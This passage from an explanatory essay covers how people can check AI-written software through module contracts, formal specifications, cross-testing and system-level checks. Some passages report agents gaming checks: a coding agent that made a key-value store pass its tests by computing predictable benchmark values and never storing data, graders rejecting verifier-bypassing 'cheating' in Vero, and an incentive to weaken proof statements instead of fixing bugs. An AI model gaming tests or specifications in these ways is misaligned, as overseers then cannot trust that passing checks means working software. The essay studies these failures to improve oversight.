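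One common mistake was to imagine an "always" that wasn't there. Suppose a bank's specification contains this rule:

transfer fails → next, the customer receives a notice

Without "always" in front, the rule applies only to the first moment of the program's run. A program that never reports a later failure would still satisfy it, so a machine-checked proof would succeed. A reader who mentally adds the "always" will approve a rule that leaves almost all of the run unconstrained.

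People also misread "until". In this logic, "the account stays frozen until the review ends" requires the review to end eventually. Half of the students in 2021 and nine of the 11 in 2022 missed that requirement in at least one translation. If the sentence is one of a module's assumptions, an overseer who makes the same mistake overlooks an "eventually" assumption, which can make circular reasoning between modules unsound.

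### Judging specifications that AI wrote

These experiments used specifications written by people or chosen by researchers. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested AI-written ones and found that programmers judged them poorly and with too much confidence. In the main experiment, 86 participants judged whether postconditions, some correct and some not, accurately described what short functions did. The researchers also varied whether the postcondition came with a plain-language comment and how good that comment was. In a second study, participants explained their reasoning aloud.

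The participants could see each function's code and knew they could treat it as correct. An overseer who doesn't read the code can compare a postcondition only with a general idea of what the module should do, which is much vaguer than code.

Studies that ask people to rate AI-written specifications report more favorable results. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten participants rated 60 specifications that AI models had derived from food-safety law and written in Gherkin, a structured form of plain English. Participants found all of them mostly or fully clear and 94% mostly or fully complete, and they called only three implausible. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students also rated formal specifications favorably. But people who tend to approve specifications would give high ratings whether or not the specifications were right. The completeness ratings are especially doubtful, because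 readers easily overlook missing clauses.

### A theorem about nothing

A specification can be wrong in ways that no proof checker will detect, such as by being trivially true. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. One system received a step with a deliberate error: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated statement is trivially true even though the original step is wrong.

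The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them is 5. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so Lean will accept a proof that 3ˣ⁺² is 51, and would also accept a proof that it is 7.

The same thing can happen in a contract. Suppose a bank charges no fee on transfers of less than a pound, and an AI agent writes:

- Precondition: the amount is a whole number of pounds, more than 0 and less than 1.
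- Postcondition: the customer pays no fee.

If a contract's precondition requires a whole number strictly between 0 and 1, no input can meet it, so any module satisfies the contract, including one that charges a fee on every transfer. The same module would satisfy the contract even if the postcondition required every balance in the bank to drop to zero.

Checking the callers would probably expose this error, because each caller has to prove that it meets the precondition, and none can. An impossible assumption about the outside world is more dangerous, since no module has to prove it. The overseer can ask for one concrete situation where all the assumptions hold, and a machine can often search for one.

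AI systems often write formal statements that don't match what people asked for, and trivial truth is one form of this mismatch. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent got 89.5% of its graduate-level Lean statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that AI models had written for programs. An agent rewarded for finished proofs also has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of fixing the bug.

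### A database that stopped storing data

Leaving out a requirement can be just as harmful. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database whose main operations are "put", which saves a value under a name called a key, and "get", which retrieves it. The agent made the database about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test.

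It did so by no longer storing the values. The benchmark generated them predictably, so the agent's program could compute each one on request. For instance, if the benchmark always saved "item-7" under the key 7, a program could return "item-7" without having saved anything. A real customer's address can't be computed from a customer number, so the program would be useless in practice.

Krentsel and colleagues identify two problems. The first is a "requirement gap" between what people want and what they write down. Nobody had written that the database must store the values it receives. The second is a "model gap" between the conditions assumed during checking and those in the real world, where values are not predictable. A more realistic benchmark would have exposed this shortcut, but the storage requirement would still have been missing.

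The case is a reason to write contracts as well as to be careful with them. An ordinary interface contract would also have caught the problem. It needs only one line, requiring "get" to return the value from the most recent "put" with the same key, whatever that value is. A program that guesses cannot satisfy this for every possible value.

Someone still has to write the line, however. Krentsel and colleagues say that few people would think to require a database to store data, and admit that they didn't think of it either. Other omissions are less obvious. For example, a contract for "put" and "get" may not specify whether the data should survive a crash. People often discover such requirements only when they see a program do something they dislike. A company might realise only after an agent has paid a large refund that it wants a person to approve them.

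Asking a second AI agent to review the result may not help, because a reviewer working from the same incomplete requirements may miss the same thing (Lorica, 2026, *One question I'd ask every team building agents*).

### A model of some other program

A proof may also be about a formal model that doesn't match the real code, as could happen with the Lean copies of CPython's functions. Tolmach and Klaus discuss this problem in their September 2026 essay, mostly using examples from outside researchers. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells verification.

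SysMoBench, a benchmark paper, describes a test in which Claude was asked to model part of Etcd, a data store that runs on several servers. Etcd's servers agree on their data using a published method called Raft, and Claude returned essentially the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code. Across leading AI models, the specifications scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real program.

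A model can also differ in one small detail. In ZooKeeper, another system that runs on several servers, the servers vote for a leader. The real code keeps only the latest vote from each server, but an AI-written model kept the old votes too. A simplified election with five servers shows why this matters:

1. Servers 1, 2 and 3 vote for A.
2. Servers 4 and 5 vote for B.
3. Server 3 changes its vote to B.

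The real code counts two votes for A and three for B, so B wins. The model still has server 3's old vote, so it counts three for each and gives both candidates a majority. The model therefore has a problem that the real code doesn't, and a different mismatch could hide a real bug.

An overseer who reads only the model can't detect this, because the model may be sensible. Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translation from code to model, ideally by a translator proved correct. The proofs about compiled programs in the previous section similarly avoid AI-written translations. It takes less work to test the model against the program on many inputs, as the CPython project did.

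A slightly inaccurate formal model can still be useful for finding bugs, because a person can confirm each bug in the real code. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude formalise the company's toolkit for building agents, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs.

### Reviewers who look at design and intent

Many programmers are already moving towards the kind of judgement that interface checking requires. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then received 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. Of the 322 people who answered a question about their focus, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Also, 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

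Some reviewers had made this shift because AI tools now catch the small mistakes first, and others because they could no longer read everything closely. Almost half (47%) said their reviews more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said less often.

The intent behind code changes has also become harder to find out. Respondents said that descriptions of changes lack necessary context less often than they used to (47% said less often, 20% more often), but that authors are more often unable to explain or justify a change (49% said more often, 26% less often). One likely reason is that AI systems write good descriptions of code that the supposed author hasn't thought about. Practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also complained that they had to reconstruct the intent behind AI-written code because no human author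 had formed one.

A contract that a person has carefully approved would give reviewers a record of what the code is meant to do. But if an AI agent writes the contract after the code, the contract may only describe what the code does.

Newman and colleagues asked developers which changes, other than using AI to review code, had helped most. Each person could choose two.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
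| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| Better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before review starts | 41% | 15% |
| Training, or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% |

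As the last row shows, few people had encountered training or sharing sessions, but most who had encountered them put them in their top two. This fits a suggestion by Siu and colleagues that people who check specifications may need practice in looking for ways to break rules, as auditors do. To record intent, one engineering manager asked his team to write a plan explaining the design and the reasons for it, and to keep it with the code.

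Reviewers who used AI did not have less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, though this may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it. Most users thought AI improved the quality of their reviews, but 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on it.

These are opinions from people at one company, and about 9% of those invited to the survey responded. The survey asked what reviewers pay attention to but didn't test whether they judge intent correctly. Given the results of Siu's experiment, they could be much less accurate than they think.

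### Making specifications easier to judge

People could well judge specifications better than these experiments suggest, partly because a specification can be much shorter than the code. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that one well-chosen invariant for a class, meaning a kind of data together with its operations, can replace hundreds of specifications for separate functions. For example, a bank could state once that no balance is ever negative, instead of repeating this for every operation. Readers could then spend more time on each rule.

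People can also reuse a specification. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote the Lean compression library discussed earlier to make it faster. In one test, the library compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in the programming language Rust, although other libraries were faster. After each rewrite, Lean rechecked the proof that decompression returns the original data, and nobody had to reread the theorem. If agents rewrite a module 50 times, the 200 minutes needed to read its 100-line contract come to four minutes per version.

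Reusing a specification also makes its omissions more dangerous. An agent that tries hundreds of ways to speed up a program has hundreds of chances to find one that satisfies the specification but defeats its purpose, as the database agent did. A specification that agents will optimise against therefore deserves a more careful first reading than usual.

Examples may help with that reading. In Greenman's study, participants also decided whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. Signs of a misreading appeared in 64 of 513 answers from the 2021 students (12%) and 4 of 116 from the participating researchers (3%). These rates are much lower than the error rates for translating formulas, though yes-or-no questions are also easier to guess. Krentsel and colleagues also note that people often find it easier to judge a specific behaviour than to state the general rule.

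An overseer could use this with Farchi's first transfer contract. A machine could generate transfers that the contract allows and describe them in plain language, for example "Alice moves £50 from Bob's account to her own". Most people would immediately see that the bank should forbid this, even if they had missed the gap when reading the contract. The examples need to include unusual cases, because ordinary ones would only encourage people to approve the contract. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs alongside a specification, and also asking people to choose the valid specification from several instead of approving or rejecting one.

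Software can run tests to help check whether a specification says what people want, but a person still has to decide what the right result of each test is. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) reports that automatically generated tests exposed wrong AI-written contracts that a smaller, hand-made set of tests would have accepted. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students each completed six verification tasks, half of them with an AI tool. The tasks came with tests that would pass only if the specifications were correct, and the students succeeded more often and worked faster with the tool. The study was very small, but it measured correctness instead of asking people whether the specifications looked right.

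A specification can also be a simple program. Tolmach and Klaus note that a formal model that runs is a useful reference for testing even before anyone proves anything. For the key-value store, the reference program could be a few lines that put each value in a list and search the list to retrieve it. It would be far too slow for real use, but most programmers could see at a glance that it stores data. A tester could send the same random keys and values to this program and to the fast database, then compare the answers. The agent's version would fail almost immediately, because it couldn't predict random values. A database that loses its data in a crash would still pass, unless someone thought to include crashes in the test.

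## Does evidence from human-written software carry over to AI-written software?

The rules for combining contracts apply no matter who wrote the modules, but the counts of faults and failures might not carry over, since nearly all of them come from human-written software. People who build a program together misunderstand one another and make different mistakes. A single AI model may write every module, along with the contracts and tests. It could be better or worse than people at making modules fit together, and its mistakes could be harder to catch because they resemble one another.

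### Writing contracts that fit together

DafnyCOMP, a benchmark introduced in *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), tests whether AI models can write matching contracts. It contains 300 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that each function meets its contract. Each program is a chain of two to five functions, with each function passing its result to the next. After the original contracts were removed, 13 models wrote new ones, and the verifier checked the whole program. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 7% of the programs in eight attempts, and most models stayed below 2%. On earlier benchmarks made of single functions, models succeeded 58% of the time or more.

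The most common problem, in 39% of the 900 failures analysed, was a contract that didn't fit the contracts of neighbouring functions. In one program, the function digitSum adds up a number's digits, and the next function requires an input of at least 0. digitSum's code was correct, but the model's contract for it left out the guarantee that the result is never negative, so the proof of the whole program failed. Modules f and g failed in the same way when f's postcondition was too weak.

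A later version by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) has 400 programs. The calls form a single chain in 300 of them and branch in the other 100. The best model verified only 2% of the chains in eight attempts.

These scores are a poor guide to the AI systems of late 2026. The 2025 test included models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody seems to have published DafnyCOMP scores for newer ones. Results on simpler tasks have improved quickly. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that success at verifying Dafny programs rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

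The way Xu and colleagues built their benchmark also suggests that the low scores depend on the conditions the model worked under. They had Claude Sonnet 4 translate 1,200 programs into verified Dafny. It translated one fragment at a time, ran the verifier after each, and had up to ten rounds to fix what failed. It succeeded on 47% of the programs, and the 300 in the benchmark came from those successes. Yet when the same model had to supply the missing contracts for these 300 programs, it succeeded on only 3% in eight attempts. It had more freedom during the translation because it could change the code and the contract together. But much of the difference probably comes from the verifier's feedback, which coding agents can normally get.

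*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of newer systems. It turned 43 real software projects into multi-module Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total. One specification requires a newly created bank account to have a balance of zero, which involves both the operation that creates accounts and the one that reads balances. Agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, met 87.3% of the specifications and completed 27 of the 43 projects.

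GPT-5.5's failures came in clusters. A project has 63 specifications on average, so if the agent had missed each one independently with a probability of 12.7%, it would almost never have completed a project of average size (0.873⁶³ is about 0.0002). Ye and colleagues found that the missing proofs in a project typically depended on the same few facts, which the agent had never discovered.

The agents had the most trouble with specifications about completeness, such as a requirement that the output account for every relevant input. These failed 47.1% of the time. Within the same project, specifications that referred to another module were hardly more difficult than the rest, so module boundaries were not the main obstacle.

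Vero doesn't test whether agents can write the contracts that an overseer would read, because people approved its specifications in advance. But the agents had to invent intermediate theorems, and in 80 of the 82 completed runs, at least one such theorem helped to prove two or more specifications. These theorems serve much the same purpose as contracts between inner modules. Newer agents can therefore often find intermediate statements that fit together, at least when somebody else has stated the overall goal.

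*KVerus* (2026) reports a larger drop in success when tasks cross file boundaries. Its tool, which writes proofs about Rust code, succeeded on 80.2% of single-file tasks and 51.0% of tasks that span several files. Vero is better evidence on this point because it compared specifications within the same projects, whereas KVerus used different sets of tasks, and the multi-file set may have been harder. KVerus does show how much the right information helps. Its tool looks up facts about the rest of the project, and repeated prompting without that help solved only 4.5% of the multi-file tasks.

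### Contracts in plain English

In *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, Li and Song (2026) tried having AI models write contracts in ordinary language. Their tool, NLForge, looks for memory errors and similar faults in C programs. It begins with functions that call no others, and summarises what each one requires and does. A requirement might be that a piece of memory "must not have been previously freed". The AI model then takes the place of the verifier, checking each caller against these interface summaries instead of the code behind them.

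Li and Song compared this with giving the same model the whole program at once. For each model, about 1,230 of the tasks contained a fault and about 1,320 did not.

| Model | Missed faults, whole program | Missed faults, using contracts | False alarms, whole program | False alarms, using contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 6 | 267 | 307 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 218 | 97 | 106 | 277 |
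| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 65 | 113 | 490 | 364 |
| Total | 301 | 216 | 863 | 948 |

Contracts helped two of the models find more faults but made the third miss more. Li and Song point out that if a summary omits a condition, the mistake spreads to every function that relies on that summary. Contracts also led to many more false alarms on programs with complicated data structures.

These results are preliminary, and the method is better suited to finding bugs than to ruling them out. CPAchecker, a conventional verifier, gave no wrong answers on a similar set of 2,786 tasks but left 247 undecided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided every case but missed 4 faults and raised 354 false alarms.

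### Do agents respect module boundaries?

Good contracts are of little use if agents gradually blur the boundaries between modules. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build programs and then extend them as new requests came in. In one of its 36 problems, the agent writes a tool for searching Python source code. Later requests add JavaScript and C++, then new kinds of search, then three more languages. An agent that hides language-specific code in a separate module, as Parnas would have advised, can add a language fairly easily, while one that writes Python-specific code throughout the program has to keep rewriting it.

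The agents' code usually got worse as they extended it. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. One function in the search tool reached 117 lines. The share of redundant or duplicated code grew in 75.5% of runs. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code had 2.0 times the share of complexity in complicated functions and 2.3 times the share of redundant or duplicated code. The human projects also deteriorated less often and by less. Asking the agents for better code made their initial code cleaner but didn't slow the decline.

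The agents had no memory of earlier conversations, and the standard instructions asked only for a working solution, so a team that gave its agents a written design might get better results. But the agents also had trouble with the basic task. None passed all the tests for any problem from start to finish, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the steps.

Much of this decay is inside functions, in code that an overseer who checks interfaces would not read. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) examined the structure between modules. It compared 74 Java projects that had started using coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of it, and counted structural problems such as circular dependencies between packages. In the six months after adoption, agents increased the amount of code by an estimated 12.8%, but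 the number of structural problems hardly changed (up 1.1%, well within chance).

Larsen and Moghaddam contrast this with an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor, where complexity rose by 41% and warnings from code-checking tools by 30%. The two studies suggest that agents make modules messier inside without yet damaging the structure between them. That would suit interface checking well, but six months is a short time in the life of a program, and people presumably still wrote or supervised much of the code in these projects.

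A count of dependencies also misses copied code. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) followed agents through several rounds of work on real projects and found that they systematically fail to reuse existing code, even functions they wrote in earlier rounds, and that the tests can still pass. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents write more redundant code than human developers do, but that reviewers react less negatively to AI-written changes.

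Duplicating code creates links between modules that their interfaces don't show. Suppose a bank's transfer module has a function that checks whether a date is a working day. An agent building the scheduled-payments module doesn't notice this function and writes another one. When the government announces an extra public holiday, a second agent updates only the transfer module. The scheduled-payments module then sends a payment on the holiday, and the transfer module rejects it. Neither module calls the other's working-day function, so their interfaces don't show that the two functions have to change together. Duplication can even make a program look more modular by conventional measures, because a duplicated function adds no dependency.

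A likely explanation is that agents see only part of a large program, but people have this problem too. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that in larger projects, a review comment is more likely to concern existing code outside the change, whether an agent or a person wrote the change. The increase was steeper for agents by a factor of 1.15, just small enough to count as negligible under the study's own rule. In over half of the agent data, however, a developer submitted the change from a personal account and may have supplied what the agent hadn't seen, so agents that work alone could do worse.

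### Twenty-seven programmers and 48 AI-written programs

If two programs fail independently, each can be used to check the other. Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million.

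In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and did not communicate. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Later work traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in the geometry. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe the experiment and repeat it with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

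Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million random inputs. On 429 of the inputs, two or more programs failed, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, the points fit, but the faulty programs output that they don't. This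 mistake appeared in programs written by different AI models and in all three programming languages.

Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. But one program accounted for more than half of all failures (10,469 of about 18,600), and voting easily overrules a single bad program. Voting can't correct an error that the majority shares, and some groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

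Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with twelve mostly small or older models and 224 programming problems. About two-thirds of the pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than they would if their failures were independent. For example, two programs that each fail 3 of 30 tests would share 0.3 failures on average (3 × 3 / 30) if their failures were independent. The overlap was larger on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values, which people are also likely to forget.

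Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the expected gain. Asking a model for an unconventional solution barely changed how much the failures overlapped. An overseer who wants a second opinion should therefore get it from a different model.

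Some of this overlap arises because certain inputs are hard for everyone. The calculation treats all inputs as equally difficult, so even authors with nothing in common would share more failures than it predicts. But shared failures weaken a cross-check whatever their cause.

### When a misunderstanding agrees with itself

Shared errors in code matter less if a proof checker checks it. A program that computed the wrong circle could not be proved correct against a correct specification, even if many other programs contained the same mistake. Shared errors are more dangerous when the same model also writes the specification and the tests.

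Suppose a bank asks for a limit of £500 a day per customer, and an AI model misreads this as £500 per account. It writes a contract for the transfer module with a per-account limit, code that enforces the limit, and tests that try to move £501 from one account. It also writes the customer app, which describes the limit as per account. The proof that the code meets the contract succeeds, the tests pass and the two modules agree, but a customer with three accounts can move £1,500 a day.

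Human teams often discover misunderstandings because two people understood a request differently and their modules don't fit together. The Mars Climate Orbiter's mixed units were such a mismatch. A single model would be more likely to use the same units throughout, so AI-written programs may have fewer mismatches of this kind. But if a model makes the same mistake everywhere, its modules can fit together without revealing it. None of these studies measured the size of either effect, so the old shares of interface faults could be too high or too low for AI-written software.

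Suppose a model misreads 50 of 1,000 requests when it writes the modules. If an independent tester misreads 5% of requests, only two or three of the 50 faulty modules will also get tests based on a misreading. If the same model writes the tests and repeats its mistake 60% of the time, 30 of them will. Both percentages are invented, but under these assumptions the overseer faces about twelve times as many undetected misunderstandings when the model writes its own tests.

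In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) explained that OpenAI already uses one model both to generate code and to review every change to its internal code. Trębacz warned that the model might come to write code in ways that its reviewer doesn't catch, and that developers were starting to treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe. Over 80% of developers' reactions to the reviews were positive, but this doesn't measure how many errors both the code generator and the reviewer missed.

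Trębacz also reported that the reviewer did much better with access to the whole codebase than with only the changed lines. A reviewer who checks a module from its contract alone loses that advantage.

### Meeting the contract but missing the point

Because training can reward AI models for getting round a check, researchers who test AI-written proofs have to screen for cheating. *DafnyPro* (2026) attributes part of the success in earlier Dafny results to "cheating", and Bursuc and colleagues checked for several ways of bypassing the verifier before counting a result. At the end of GPT-5.5's runs in Vero, about one in seven of its unmet specifications, or a little under 2% of all specifications, had failed because the graders rejected its answer as cheating.

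Automatic screening can catch tricks that bypass the verifier, but a program that satisfies a weak contract is a different problem because it breaks no rule. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their benchmark that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had lost conditions when an AI model translated them from another language, and in others the human authors had left something out.

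An agent may also exploit a gap in a contract for a good reason. In five of Vero's runs, agents replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. They then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithm. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient. For a bank, this could be a good trade or a serious problem, depending on how often the module runs. An overseer who cares about speed needs to specify it in the contract or measure it separately.

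Human programmers also sometimes do the minimum that a test requires, but they usually know unwritten things about a program's purpose, and they rarely try hundreds of versions of a module. Most faults counted in human projects are accidents, and contracts probably catch fewer of the faults that arise when an author is trying to pass the check. Module-by-module review generally protects less against an author who intends harm than against one who makes mistakes.

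### What AI makes affordable

AI authors also have advantages that evidence from human-written software doesn't reflect. Writing a contract for every function would be too much work for most human teams, but NLForge does it automatically. The proof projects of 2026 covered far more code than human experts could have verified in the same time.

Agents can also check the contracts themselves. In Vero, an agent could submit a machine-checked proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, that several specifications contradicted one another, or that the supplied code was wrong. While Ye and colleagues were building the benchmark, these proofs revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. An overseer could ask agents for such proofs, which would expose contradictions like the one between call waiting and call forwarding, as long as somebody had written both rules in formal logic.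 They wouldn't expose the problem with the £500 limit, because a limit per account is logically consistent.

Writing the same program many times has also become easy, and disagreements between the versions can reveal an unclear contract. In the missile-interceptor experiment, some programs failed because the specification didn't make clear how to measure an angle. Programmers could measure either the angle inside a corner or the rest of the full turn around it. Both methods lead to the same decision in exact arithmetic, but the specification required comparisons with a small tolerance, which sometimes made the decisions differ. An overseer could give a contract to several different models and look first at the inputs on which their programs disagree. This would miss any misreading that all the models share.

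AI could also reduce the work of restructuring a program, which Mozilla's developers did by hand in 1998. So far, agents don't seem to readily restructure code on their own. In Vero, they settled on their code early and spent the rest of the time on proofs. When they got stuck on a proof, they kept working on it instead of changing the code to make it easier to verify. An overseer may have to assign restructuring as a separate task.

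AI may make fewer careless mistakes too. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 37,623 changes that coding agents and people submitted to public projects up to July 2025. The odds that a change contained a security warning sign were 37% lower for agents than for people, mainly because agents less often wrote passwords into the code or used risky commands that run text as a program.

Mistakes like these mostly occur inside modules. If AI reduces them and cross-module faults stay as common as before, a larger share of the remaining faults will lie between modules. In the earlier example of 1,000 faults, 390 crossed modules and 610 did not. Halving the internal faults would leave 695 faults and raise the cross-module share from 39% to 56%.

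## What still has to be checked on the whole system?

Some faults between modules can be detected only where the complete task is visible. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) makes this point about computer networks, using the example of copying a file from computer A to computer B.

A program on A reads the file from disk and hands it to the network in pieces. A program on B collects the pieces and writes them to its own disk. The disk may return wrong data, the software may copy it wrongly, the memory may have a momentary error, the network may lose or alter a piece, and either computer may crash halfway. A designer could try to strengthen every stage, but Saltzer and colleagues preferred a single check at the end:

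1. A keeps a checksum with the file, which is a short number computed from the contents.
2. After the transfer, B reads its copy back from disk and computes the checksum again.
3. B sends the result to A, which compares the two numbers.
4. If they differ, the program starts the transfer again.

The final check catches damage from any stage, including damage from causes the designer never thought of. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of the five threats, so the program would still need this check.

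A network at M.I.T. checked data on every hop from one gateway computer to the next, without checking the whole transfer from end to end. Programmers assumed that the hop checks made transfers reliable, but nothing protected the data while a gateway held it. One faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes, which corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. The owners had to compare their files with old listings by hand.

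Checking the parts still saves time. If a network loses one piece in 100, a file of 500 pieces arrives complete in 0.7% of attempts (0.99⁵⁰⁰), so a program that resends the whole file after each failure would need about 150 attempts on average. If the network loses one piece in 100,000, the first attempt nearly always succeeds. Module checks help an overseer in a similar way by catching simple bugs early, since a whole-system test is of little use if those bugs make it fail every few seconds.

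Saltzer and colleagues also apply the argument to duplicates. A network can discard extra copies that it made itself, but if an application sends a request twice, the network treats the two requests as different messages. Similarly, to catch the bank's double payment, some part of the system must have records of both the retry and the hand-made payment, and of which bill they are for.

File transfer is unusually easy to check, because a checksum takes little computation and covers nearly everything the user wants. No checksum can test whether a system keeps salaries private or recovers from overload, so an overseer needs several methods.

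### Proving a few global properties

One method, described earlier, is to have an agent prove a statement about the whole system from the modules' contracts. The overseer reads only the statement, but choosing the right one can be difficult. Take "no payment is taken twice":

- *No transfer number appears twice among the debits.* The double payment satisfies this, because the retry and the hand-made payment have different numbers.
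- *No bill has more than one debit.* This rules out the double payment, but it also stops customers from paying in instalments.
- *The debits for a bill never add up to more than the amount due.* This allows instalments and rules out the double payment, as long as every payment records which bill it is for.

A person has to decide which of these the bank means. Proof is the only method here that covers every permitted sequence of events, but it finds only violations of properties that someone has stated.

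### Testing systems against each other

Another method needs no formal statement. Testers connect two real systems, pass data between them and look for disagreements. Tang and colleagues did this with Spark, which processes data, and Hive, which stores it in tables. They wrote data through one interface and read it back through the same interface or another, using three interfaces and three file formats. They generated 422 test values from the public documentation, of which 210 were valid and 212 invalid, and made three checks:

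- Valid data should come back unchanged.
- The systems should reject invalid data, or correct it and say so.
- Different interfaces and formats should give the same result.

This simple test exposed the 15 discrepancies mentioned earlier. In one, Spark could not read back certain small whole numbers it had just written, because the Avro file format had stored them as a larger type of number and no code converted them back. In seven, the interfaces handled errors differently. For example, a decimal with too many digits caused an error through one interface but became an empty value through another.

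The developers acknowledged nine of the discrepancies and confirmed two as bugs. Eight depended on settings that users could change, so the tests should use the planned configuration. A person also has to decide which side of a discrepancy is right. An error message may be better than an empty value in a bank's ledger, but worse in a report that has to run overnight.

Generating the inputs is easy. Running several systems together is harder, because such tests sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to any change. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites an estimate that investigating tests that fail this way cost Microsoft about $7.2 million for a single product. Tests that run several systems together are good at finding mismatched data, but they rarely reproduce an unusual delay.

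### Running the whole system under faults

Simulation can produce those delays deliberately. The company Antithesis runs a complete distributed system inside a simulated environment, sends it random inputs, and disrupts the connections between its computers. The simulation is deterministic, so engineers can replay a failure exactly.

In 2026, TW Lim, Marco Primi and Rohan Padhye of Antithesis described using it on programs that implement Raft, a published method for getting several servers to agree on the order of commands. In the test, a client sent random data to three servers, and each server counted the commands it applied and kept a running checksum of their contents. After the same number of commands, all three checksums should match. In one run they matched for 243 commands, and then one server applied a different 244th command from the other two.

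The team found bugs in every Raft program it tested. The most serious one it described was in HashiCorp Raft, which several widely used infrastructure tools rely on. Raft servers elect a leader for each numbered term, and the bug can occur like this:

1. Server B wins the election for term 6. Because of network trouble, server A has just received an old vote and believes that it leads term 5.
2. A customer's command reaches A, which starts to record it.
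3. A routine "I am the leader" message arrives from B. A separate part of A's program handles it immediately and changes A's term number to 6.
4. A finishes recording the command, labels it "term 6" and sends it to the others.
5. B, the real leader of term 6, sends out a different command for the same position. The labels are identical, so some servers keep one command and some keep the other.

Raft's designers implicitly assumed that each server handles one event at a time. HashiCorp's developers added a shortcut that broke this assumption, probably to avoid unnecessary elections. The other two bugs, both in features that Raft's formal specification doesn't cover, left a server or the whole group stuck. The team found them by switching off the disruptions and checking whether the servers started making progress again. This is a practical but incomplete way to test a requirement that something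 eventually happens.

Antithesis sells this service, and its article gives no price and no comparison with other tools. But other people can check the findings, because the article includes logs and step-by-step explanations, and the team published its bug report and test program. The article also says a junior engineer could write the test in less than a day.

Other researchers have had similar results. *Kairos* (2026), a tool for testing the core of mobile phone networks, found 20 new failures caused by timing. In three of them, a system used the result of a request without checking that the request had succeeded. *CSnake* (2025) links the effects of separate faults to look for failures that sustain themselves.

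A person still has to decide what must stay true and which disruptions are realistic. A simulation also needs a stand-in for every outside service, and the stand-in may be built on the same mistaken assumptions about that service as the program under test.

### Starting from unacceptable outcomes

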